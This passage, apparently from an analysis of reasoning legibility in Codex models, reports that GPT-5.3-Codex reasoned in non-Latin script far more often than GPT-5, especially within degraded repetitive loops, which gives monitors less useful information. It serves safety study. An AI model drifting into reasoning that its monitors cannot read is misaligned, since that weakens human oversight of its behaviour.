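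OpenAI has published no equivalent results for codex-1, GPT-5-Codex or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and further reinforcement learning could change how a model reasons. Apollo found a sign of this in GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI, 0.55% of that model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times GPT-5's rate of 0.016%. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentences, so a monitor might still interpret them correctly. But they appeared more often when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, which would give a monitor less useful information.
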